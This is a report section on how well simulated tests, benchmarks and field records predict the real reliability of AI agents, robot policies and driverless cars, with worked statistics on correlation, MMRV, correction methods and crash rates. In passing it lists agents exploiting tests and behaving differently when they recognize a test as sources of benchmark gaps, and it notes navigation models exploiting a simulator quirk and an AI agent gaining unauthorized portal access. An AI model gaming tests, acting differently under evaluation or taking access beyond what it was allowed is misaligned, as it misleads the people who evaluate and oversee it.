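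Recalibrating the alarm for new conditions might take only 19 successful trials per task, but someone has to notice that the conditions have changed. An increase in false alarms can be a sign of this. For example, a detector with a 5% limit on false alarms might raise alarms in 6 of the next 20 successful trials. With a typical threshold, the chance of that under the old conditions is well below 1 in 100, so the staff should stop relying on the detector until they have recalibrated it.

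## Simulated tests as predictors of real performance

NVIDIA argues for replacing most physical robot trials with simulated ones because physical trials are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. A simulator can return every object to its exact starting position and run tests that would be too risky for hardware. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, the best-known simulator for this purpose, as about seven times as fast as a real robot when run on one consumer graphics card. In the paper's physical tests, operators stopped a barely trained policy after two trials of opening and closing drawers because it might have damaged the robot.

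A simulator can predict how policies will rank on real robots, how large the differences between them will be, or what their success rates will be. Each of these is a stronger claim than the one before. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy can use the ranking alone, but a canteen deciding whether a robot is good enough needs the success rate. Li and colleagues aim to predict only relative performance and don't want simulation to replace physical tests entirely.

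### Correlation and rank violation

Let x be each policy's real success rate and y its simulated one, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (x, y) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It ranges from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, their rank violation vᵢⱼ is the real difference |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and otherwise it is 0. The MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

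MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

The table shows both measures for four invented policies in four simulators. It also shows the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

| | Real | Shifted | Close pair swapped | Top pair swapped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 90% | 66% |
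| Policy 4 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Pearson r | | 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Spearman | | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the "shifted" simulator, every score is 20 points too high. The scores deviate from their mean by −25, −5, 5 and 25 points in both reality and simulation, so r = 1300/1300 = 1, and no pair is in the wrong order. The simulator is perfect by both measures, but a canteen that used it and required 85% success would accept policy 4, which scores 90% in simulation and succeeds in 70% of real trials.

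The "compressed" simulator shrinks the 50-point difference between the best and worst policies to 10 points, but it also has a correlation of 1, because any rising straight line does. An evaluator who claims that a simulator gets the differences between policies right must therefore also report the slope of the line, and one who claims that it gets the success rates right must report the average gap between simulated and real rates.

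The third simulator ranks policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 10 points, so each has a worst violation of 0.10, the other two policies have none, and the average is 0.05. Swapping policies 3 and 4 instead gives the same Spearman correlation but twice the MMRV, because choosing the wrong one of those two lowers real success by 20 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports all three measures, partly because Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

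Some studies calculate one correlation over several tasks, which can hide errors in how a simulator ranks policies. For example, one policy might succeed in 80% of real trials at an easy task and 10% at a hard one, while a second succeeds in 90% and 20%. If a simulator swaps the two policies' scores, it ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks. The correlation over the four results is still 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation, as they do in real trials. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way because four methods per task are too few for stable rank statistics, but it also reports MMRV for each task.

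### SIMPLER

Before SIMPLER, researchers had compared simulated and real results for robots that navigate through buildings. SIMPLER established the approach for generalist policies that control robot arms. The policies learn from real data, and the simulator is used only to test them. SIMPLER reduces two kinds of mismatch between the simulator and the laboratory without trying to build an exact replica, which would require knowing the friction and centre of mass of every object.

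The same command can move a simulated arm differently from a real one, so the researchers replay recorded commands in the simulator and adjust the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm follows the recorded path. The simulation can also look different from the real scene. To reduce this difference, they place a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, project real textures onto the objects and adjust the arm's colours.

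The MMRV for three policies on drawer tasks fell from 0.087 with no visual corrections to 0.050 with all of them. But correcting the background and the drawer while leaving the arm alone raised it to 0.142. Li and colleagues suspect that mixing realistic and unrealistic parts in one scene confuses the policies.

The main comparison on one type of robot covered six policies on three tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The full set of physical trials per policy was 75, 60 and 54 for these tasks, respectively. Averaged over the tasks, the Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056, close to the values in the "close pair swapped" column above. A less resource-intensive method, which compares the movements a policy predicts with recorded human demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

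The six policies differed widely in performance, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Three were versions of the same policy, RT-1, at different stages of training, and the earliest succeeded in 13% of real trials with the can and in hardly any of the other trials. If a simulator's scores differ from the real success rates by a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.95. But developers usually have to choose among good policies with similar success rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same simulator's correlation falls to about 0.45.

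SIMPLER's evidence is weaker for the strongest claim, that simulated success rates match real ones. Even with all the visual corrections, simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by 13.6 percentage points. Varying the mass and friction of objects within plausible ranges changed success rates by up to 15%, although the ranking of policies stayed much the same. The simulated success rate therefore depends partly on physical properties that nobody has measured.

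Simulated tests predict real performance much better when the simulator closely copies the real setup. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and a general simulated benchmark on four tasks. With simulations built to mirror the real experiments, the correlation rose to 0.895.

### RoboLab and X2Real

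The agreement figures for two newer simulators rest on quite different comparisons.

| Simulator | Policies compared | Tasks | Physical evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, main comparison | 6 | 3 types, the same in both | 54 to 75 trials per task for most policies | Mean r 0.924, mean MMRV 0.056 |
| RoboLab | 4 | 120 simulated, different real ones | Ability scores from RoboArena | Spearman 1.00, r 0.68 |
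| X2Real | 1 | 8, the same in both | Trials of one policy, number not given with the result | r 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |

For RoboLab, Yang and colleagues ran each policy ten times on each of 120 simulated tasks and took the real-world results from RoboArena's paired comparisons. The four policies ranked in the same order on both benchmarks. This is encouraging because the tasks were different, but a random ordering of four policies would match 1 time in 24. The two weakest policies also scored only 5.0% and 3.4% in RoboLab, and that gap is no larger than its margin of error, even if all 1,200 trials per policy are treated as independent. If those two had swapped places, the Spearman correlation between the rankings would have been 0.8 instead of 1.

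The Pearson correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret because RoboArena's ability scores don't increase linearly with success rates, so even a perfect simulator could have a correlation below 1. RoboLab's comparison therefore supports the claim about ranking but can't test either of the stronger claims.

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from X Square Robot, describes a closer match between the physical and simulated tasks. The company rebuilt eight real tasks in its simulator, trained one of its own policies, wall-oss-0.5, only on real demonstrations, and tested it in both settings. The report's main correlation, 0.84, compares the policy's average real and simulated progress scores across the eight tasks. It indicates how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this policy, but not whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly. With only eight data points, the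 standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.97.

Simulated and real results agreed much better on the five easier tasks (a correlation of 0.96 for success) than on all eight. On one of the three precision tasks, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, its first attempt often failed, and the legs of the glasses sometimes folded, leaving the glasses in a position the policy couldn't handle.

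Similar success rates can also come from different behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. It picked up the real spoon at the first attempt, but needed about ten attempts in the simulated trial that the company examined, and the company saw such retries in nearly every simulated trial. Using the simulation to study how often the robot drops things, or how long it takes, would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion, even though the simulated success rate was fairly accurate.

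### Testing inside a learned video model

SIMPLER, RoboLab and X2Real calculate motion from physical laws and need three-dimensional models of the objects. A learned world model instead predicts video. The evaluator gives it an image of the starting scene, and the policy chooses its next movements. The world model then generates the images the cameras should record if the arm made those movements. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats until the trial ends. A grader then judges the video.

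*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a recent example called RoboWorld, which tests policies in a learned video simulator and grades them with a vision-language model. Across eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. Even with so few policies, the 95% interval for that correlation stays above 0.9. The scores could still all be too high or too low, because Pearson correlation does not measure whether two sets of scores agree in absolute terms.

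WorldArena, a 2026 study covered in the survey, found that a world model's visual quality was only weakly to moderately related to its usefulness for robot tasks. Some world models were also better at testing policies than others. CtrlWorld's results closely matched those of a conventional simulator, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's were less similar. Because that comparison was with another simulator, it can't show how well either model predicts a real robot's behaviour.

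In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) expect such models to make new scenes quicker to set up, but warn that they can hallucinate and have trouble reproducing real motion. For example, a model trained mostly on videos of successful grasps might show a cup rising with the gripper when the real grasp would have missed. The policy would then continue as if it had picked up the cup, and the grader would see a convincing success.

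### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still help to estimate a real success rate if the evaluator measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference does this by running some trials twice, once on the robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene:

corrected rate = mean of the simulated results + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Say that a policy succeeds in 850 of 1,000 simulated trials. The evaluator also runs 50 paired trials on other layouts, with these results:

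| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 32 | 0 |
| Robot fails | 10 | 8 |

In these pairs, the policy succeeds 84% of the time in simulation and 64% on the robot. Subtracting this 20-point gap from the overall simulated success rate of 85% gives a corrected rate of 65%. The margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 13 for the 50 physical trials alone. Reaching 11 points without simulation would take about 69 physical trials, 19 more than with it.

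Running a million simulated trials would hardly reduce the margin of error further, because the correction still rests on 50 pairs of simulated and real trials. The margin depends mainly on how well the simulator predicts the robot's result on each layout. If the simulator's successes and failures were unrelated to the robot's, the margin would be about 17 points, and the real trials alone would give a more precise estimate.

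Badithela and colleagues used this method, which they call SureSim, with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and scored partial progress as well as complete success. In the first experiment, they took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects, using 60 objects at a time and averaging the scores from five starting positions for each. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points and reduced the physical testing needed by over 25%.

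They then tested a version of π0 on 60 pairs of objects and starting positions. With all four positions included, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the physical trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. π0 did well at the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. The same may happen with highly reliable policies if their few failures come from details that the simulator leaves out.

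The corrected interval's guarantee assumes that the evaluator draws all the scenes at random from the conditions of interest and chooses the paired scenes at random from among them. The experiments only approximated this. The extra simulated objects came from a digital library, and the researchers removed those without a counterpart among the real objects. If the remaining library objects were still easier to pick up than the real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials wouldn't reveal the error.

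Building a simulator for a single test may take more work than it saves. With 60 pairs, a saving of 20% to 25% is somewhere between 12 and 20 physical trials, and someone had to model the objects, cameras, table and lighting. The method makes more sense for a laboratory that will test many policies in the same setup. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

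### Simulated customers and mock tools

Software is easier to reproduce accurately in a test than physical objects are. A shop can run the same database code in a test as in real use, so a mock tool can behave exactly like the real one in ordinary cases. Differences are more likely to appear when something goes wrong. A real payment service might send a refund and then time out before confirming it, while the mock either sends the refund and confirms it or returns an error without sending it. An agent that retries after every error would pass the test but refund some real customers twice.

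Customers are harder to simulate. The simulated customer in τ-bench has a clear goal and no reason to lose patience, but impatience in real customers can change which agent performs better. Suppose Agent G asks one question per request and succeeds with 85% of simulated customers, while Agent H asks six and succeeds with 95%. If real customers have a 5% chance of giving up at each question, the success rates fall to 81% for Agent G and 70% for Agent H. When a customer gives up, the agent also misses the kind of replies that may have helped agents in the Princeton study judge their own success.

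The correlations reported for robots are not evidence that simulated customers behave like real ones. To test whether they do, a shop could take a random sample of real conversations, restore a copy of the database as it stood before each one, and run the agent again with a simulated customer who has the same facts as the real one. If the agent succeeded in 77 of 100 real conversations and 89 of their simulated copies, the simulation overstated its success rate by 12 percentage points. The shop would then correct a success rate of 88% over thousands of simulated conversations to 76%.

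Comparing two agents is harder because each real request can go to only one of them. The shop would have to assign requests to the agents at random and check whether the one that does better with real customers also does better in simulation.

### New policies and policies trained in the simulator

How closely simulated results match real ones depends on the policies tested as well as the simulator. *AutoEval* reports that a policy called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulation but had a high success rate on the real task. The remaining gaps between simulation and reality affect each policy differently, so a simulator that accurately predicted the performance of earlier policies may not do so for a new one.

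Li and colleagues found that one policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded at a simulated task when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. When they covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy. The simulator had correctly revealed this weakness, but a test using only the original colours would have put Octo-Base's success rate at zero.

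X2Real reports simulated scores for policies very different from wall-oss-0.5, the policy the company checked against real results. These include GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that takes images as input and outputs gripper positions. The agreement between simulated and real results for wall-oss-0.5 is weak evidence that Astra's simulated score predicts its real one.

The correlation of 0.84 came from a version of wall-oss-0.5 trained without any simulated data, but the other policies in X2Real's main results were trained on demonstrations from the simulator. A policy trained this way can learn the simulator's quirks, including ones that make a task easier than it is in reality. X Square Robot tries to limit this by using different scenes for training and testing, but both use the same simulated physics.

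*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared nine navigation models in a simulator and on a real robot and found a correlation of only 0.18 between success in the two settings. The simulator ranked nine of the 36 possible pairs of models in the opposite order from the real tests. One reason was that the simulator let a robot that hit an obstacle slide along it. The models had learned to use this to get past obstacles, but the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Simulated and real results agreed more closely after the researchers turned sliding off.

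Choosing policies by their simulated scores can produce a similar error even without any training in the simulator. If a developer has 20 versions that all succeed in 60% of real trials, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest simulated score will average about 75% and will belong to the version that the simulator overrates most. Fifty new paired trials of that version, as in the worked example above, would usually reveal a 15-point error, because the correction doesn't depend on how well the simulator predicted earlier policies.

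## Measures taken in real use

Simulated and physical tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. Once a system is in use, customers and workplaces supply the conditions, and its owner can count what goes wrong. To turn a count into a rate, the owner divides it by exposure, the amount of use over which the events happened, such as tasks, hours or miles:

rate = number of events / exposure

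Owners can count several kinds of event:

| Event | Refund agent | Table-clearing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: a person corrects, stops or rescues the system | A clerk changes the amount before the refund goes out | A worker frees a jammed gripper |
| Handover: the system passes the work to a person | The agent sends an unclear request to a clerk | The arm signals that it can't grasp a plate |
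| Reversal: someone undoes completed work | The shop takes back a refund | Staff retrieve a fork from the trash |
| Complaint | A customer writes that the money never arrived | A diner objects to a dirty table |
| Near miss | A refund to a stranger fails only because the card has expired | The arm passes too close to a hand |
| Incident: actual harm or a serious breach | The agent reveals a customer's address | The arm injures someone |

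Counts of complaints, reversals and handovers shouldn't be added together. One wrong refund can be counted twice, first as a complaint and then as a reversal, and a handover may be what the owner wants when the agent is unsure.

### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose two robot arms each try to clear 1,000 tables. Arm P takes 100 hours, clears 900 tables and needs 45 interventions. Arm Q takes 50 hours, clears 600 tables and needs 36 interventions.

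| Interventions per | Arm P | Arm Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tables attempted | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 hours | 45 | 72 |
| 100 tables cleared | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Arm Q needs 20% less help per table attempted but 60% more per hour. The hourly rate matters most to the worker who supervises the arm, because it determines how often she has to stop her own work. A manager who pays for cleared tables would look at the last row. Arm Q's lower rate per attempt could also mean that staff let it fail when they could have stepped in, so an intervention rate should be reported with a success rate.

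### Coding agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. It covers only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic can't reliably tell which of those calls belong to the same piece of work.

How often users interrupt an agent depends partly on how they supervise it, so the interruption rate is not simply a failure rate. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, a turn being the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. But experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Someone who approves each action beforehand can refuse a bad one, and so seldom needs to interrupt.

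Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, at least 19% came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive in 17%.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, with Claude itself judging success. Fewer interventions per session is a good sign if sessions stayed about the same length. If sessions had shrunk from 60 turns to 30, for example, the intervention rate per turn would have risen from 9% to 11%.

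In Anthropic's tool-call data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). At that rate, a job with 50 tool calls would contain 0.4 irreversible actions on average, so up to 40% of such jobs could include at least one. Anthropic also found some human involvement in 73% of calls, but treats this figure as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes wrongly detected human involvement.

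OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts interventions only in successful tasks. Over six months, more than half of OpenAI researchers' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the 35% success rate reported earlier for tasks of this length applies to the same work, agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 tasks without help. The 35% describes agents and researchers working together, though agents might have completed some of the tasks with interventions alone.

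#### Merges and reverts

Software companies keep unusually good records of changes that are later undone. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues merge it if they accept it, and a revert can undo it later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

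At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before, 1.8 times as many pull requests, and about 2.25 times as many changed lines of code. Reverts therefore fell about 22% per pull request and 38% per changed line. These two rates are better measures of the quality of a change, but reverts per developer are closer to what the company's customers experience, since customers face the total number of faults.

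He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of work not merged grew from 9% to 15%. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

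Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable merge rate is weaker evidence of stable quality when humans review fewer of the changes. The researchers see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage, because merges and reverts don't capture undiscovered defects, service incidents or code that has become hard to maintain.

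### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Robots have no equivalent public record. Most published figures come from manufacturers and tend to give more detail about how much the robots were used than about their failures.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW car plant and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The job allowed 84 seconds per cycle, including 37 for loading. Figure's targets were more than 99% correct placements and no interventions in each shift, but it did not report how many interventions the robots actually needed. Even 99% correct placement would mean about 900 misplaced parts, or one every 83 minutes.

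In the same month, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse boxes) at a site in Georgia. This self-reported total measures only exposure, or how much work the robots did. To judge reliability, a buyer would also need the number of dropped totes, interventions and robot hours.

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its newer policy, π*0.6, had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. A robot that needed interventions at random times, averaging one an hour, would still get through two hours without any about 14% of the time. One such run in one home therefore doesn't rule out that the robot needs regular help.

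### Driverless cars

The largest physical record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

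The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 or so that the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is wide, from roughly 0.002 to 0.03, but its upper end is still less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference.

#### How Waymo matches the miles

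The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Within each area, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. This doesn't fully match the human driving to Waymo's. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

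Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes, because counting crashes would make human drivers look too safe. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Counting vehicles raises the human rate for the whole United States from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. For the injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's rate would still be lower, but eight percentage points of its advantage depend on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

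#### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 automated-car crashes met that standard, even counting doubtful cases.

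Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two qualifying crashes.

How much safer Waymo appears in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap may come from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the wider urban area and Waymo gives most weight to the streets it uses most. Waymo's injury rate in the city was lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 90% in its own analysis and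 76% in the independent one.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.

The independent count has weaknesses too. It depends on judgement, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. The federal database held 1,692 records for 977 separate incidents, so counting records would overstate the number of incidents by 73%. In June 2025, the government raised the damage threshold for reporting, which can reduce the number of reports even if the cars drive no differently. No other company publishes enough mileage for the same comparison, so the result applies only to Waymo.

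It also applies only to the places and conditions in the record. Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The president of IIHS accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker for information in unusual situations, so the crash rates are for cars with that support.

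#### Why disengagements compare companies badly

California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which happen when the software gives up control because of a fault or the test driver takes over for safety. The number of test miles per disengagement appears to show which companies' cars are more reliable.

However, companies decide how cautious their drivers should be and which takeovers count. Suppose two companies test identical software over 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and reports 100 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and reports 10. The second appears ten times as reliable, although its testing is more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads. The reports cover testing but not commercial driverless service, so a company's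 most mature operation may not appear in them.

Disengagements are more useful for tracking one company over time, provided it keeps its rules and routes the same. A sudden increase after a software update would then be a reason to investigate.

### What the records miss

People tend to give an agent work they expect it to do well. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that reviewers merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex faster than those from other agents, and suggests that developers may use Codex more often for well-defined or simpler tasks.

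The choice of which jobs each agent gets can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose Agent J gets 900 easy jobs and 100 hard ones, and succeeds at 95% of the easy jobs and 40% of the hard ones. Agent K gets 500 of each and succeeds at 97% and 50%. Agent K is better at both kinds of job, but its overall success rate is only 73.5%, compared with 89.5% for Agent J. Comparing the agents separately on easy and hard jobs solves the problem in this example. But real records seldom include how hard a job was, so assigning jobs at random is safer.

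Human supervisors also bias failure counts, because the failures they prevent aren't counted. Before most of its driving was driverless, Waymo estimated this effect by simulating what would have happened if its test drivers hadn't taken over. In a 2020 analysis of 6.1 million miles in Arizona, it counted 18 actual collisions or contacts and another 29 in simulation, so the actual events were 38% of the total. Counting every takeover as a failure would overstate the number of failures, since many drivers take over when the car wouldn't have failed.

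Other failures go unnoticed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a human review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than that of other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so how people work with AI may matter more than whether they use it.

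The recorded failure rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that someone notices. If the true rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the share noticed falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded rate stays at 1.6%. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found is therefore hard to interpret, because human review also fell. A company can estimate how many faults it misses by examining a random sample of accepted work. If it finds 8 faults in 200 changes that nobody had questioned, it has missed about 4 faults per 100 such changes, in addition to those it already knew about.

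Delays in finding failures can make the failure rate look too low, even when someone eventually finds them. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always one month later, and the number of changes doubles from 1,000 in March to 2,000 in April. April's records then show 2,000 new changes and 20 reverts of March's changes, a rate of 1%. Matching each revert to the month of the original change gives the correct 2%, but only after a month's wait.

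Serious incidents can take months to surface. In the 2026 Medicare portal case, an AI agent gained access in June, the company responsible learned of it in August, and the government heard in September. If the company had calculated its June incident rate in July, it would have left this case out, and a regulator relying on company reports would have missed the case until September. Recent months in any incident record are therefore likely to look better than they were, and a company that publishes incident rates should revise them as late reports arrive.

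## The gap between benchmark scores and reliability in use

A buyer usually has to choose a system before there are any records of its use, and at that point the main evidence is a benchmark score. Let B be the probability that the system passes a trial of the benchmark, and let R be its deployed reliability. Then

gap = B − R

B and R can differ for five reasons:

- The tasks in use differ from those in the benchmark.
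- Users apply a different standard of success.
- The model saw the answers in training, or the agent exploits the test.
- The system has different tools in use, and people help it.
- The system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

To separate them, an evaluator could start from the benchmark and change one condition at a time. Here is an invented example for a coding agent:

| Condition changed | Success rate | Change in points |
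|---|---|---|
| None (the benchmark as published) | 80% | |
| Known answers blocked | 70% | −10 |
| The company's reviewers judge the work | 42% | −28 |
| The company's own tasks | 34% | −8 |
| The company's tools, and developers who give feedback | 66% | +32 |
| No sign that the work is a test | 64% | −2 |

The gap is only 16 points because the developers' help offsets most of the losses. If the company stopped giving feedback, the success rate might fall by half, and nobody could predict that from B and R alone. The size of each change also depends on the order of the steps. Feedback adds 32 points here but would add much less if the reviewers accepted nearly everything.

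### Passing the tests and passing review

Software is a good field for comparing standards of success, because code can pass every automated test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of trials. METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

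Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to estimate how often passing code is unacceptable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not work correctly.

The experiment also suggests that the stricter standard made a larger difference than the change in tasks. The issues had taken people 1.3 hours on average. For a task of that length, the time horizons METR published for this model imply a success rate of about 43%, close to the 38% measured by the automated tests. Judged by those tests, the real issues were about as hard as METR's benchmark tasks, though the 38% has a margin of error of 19 points.

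METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged in the past, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below their automated test scores before this adjustment, and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

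Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the earlier formula for grader errors would correct the 34% to (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.32) = 41%, not 50%, so the real difference could be larger than 24 points.

Some maintainers objected only to style, while others found that a patch broke other code or failed to fix the issue. Better instructions might solve many style problems. METR stresses that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

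### How SWE-bench lost its value

Automated tests can also reject good work. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A patch passes if it passes the tests written for the original fix and breaks none of the older tests. Some of these tests rejected correct patches, so software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI presented these as a more reliable measure in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Epoch AI, a research organization, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed.

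OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests require a function name that does not appear in the instructions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

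METR's maintainers found this problem much less often. For 27 issues, they reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible, partly because the maintainers applied a higher standard. A patch that works correctly but fails an unfair test can still be too badly written to merge.

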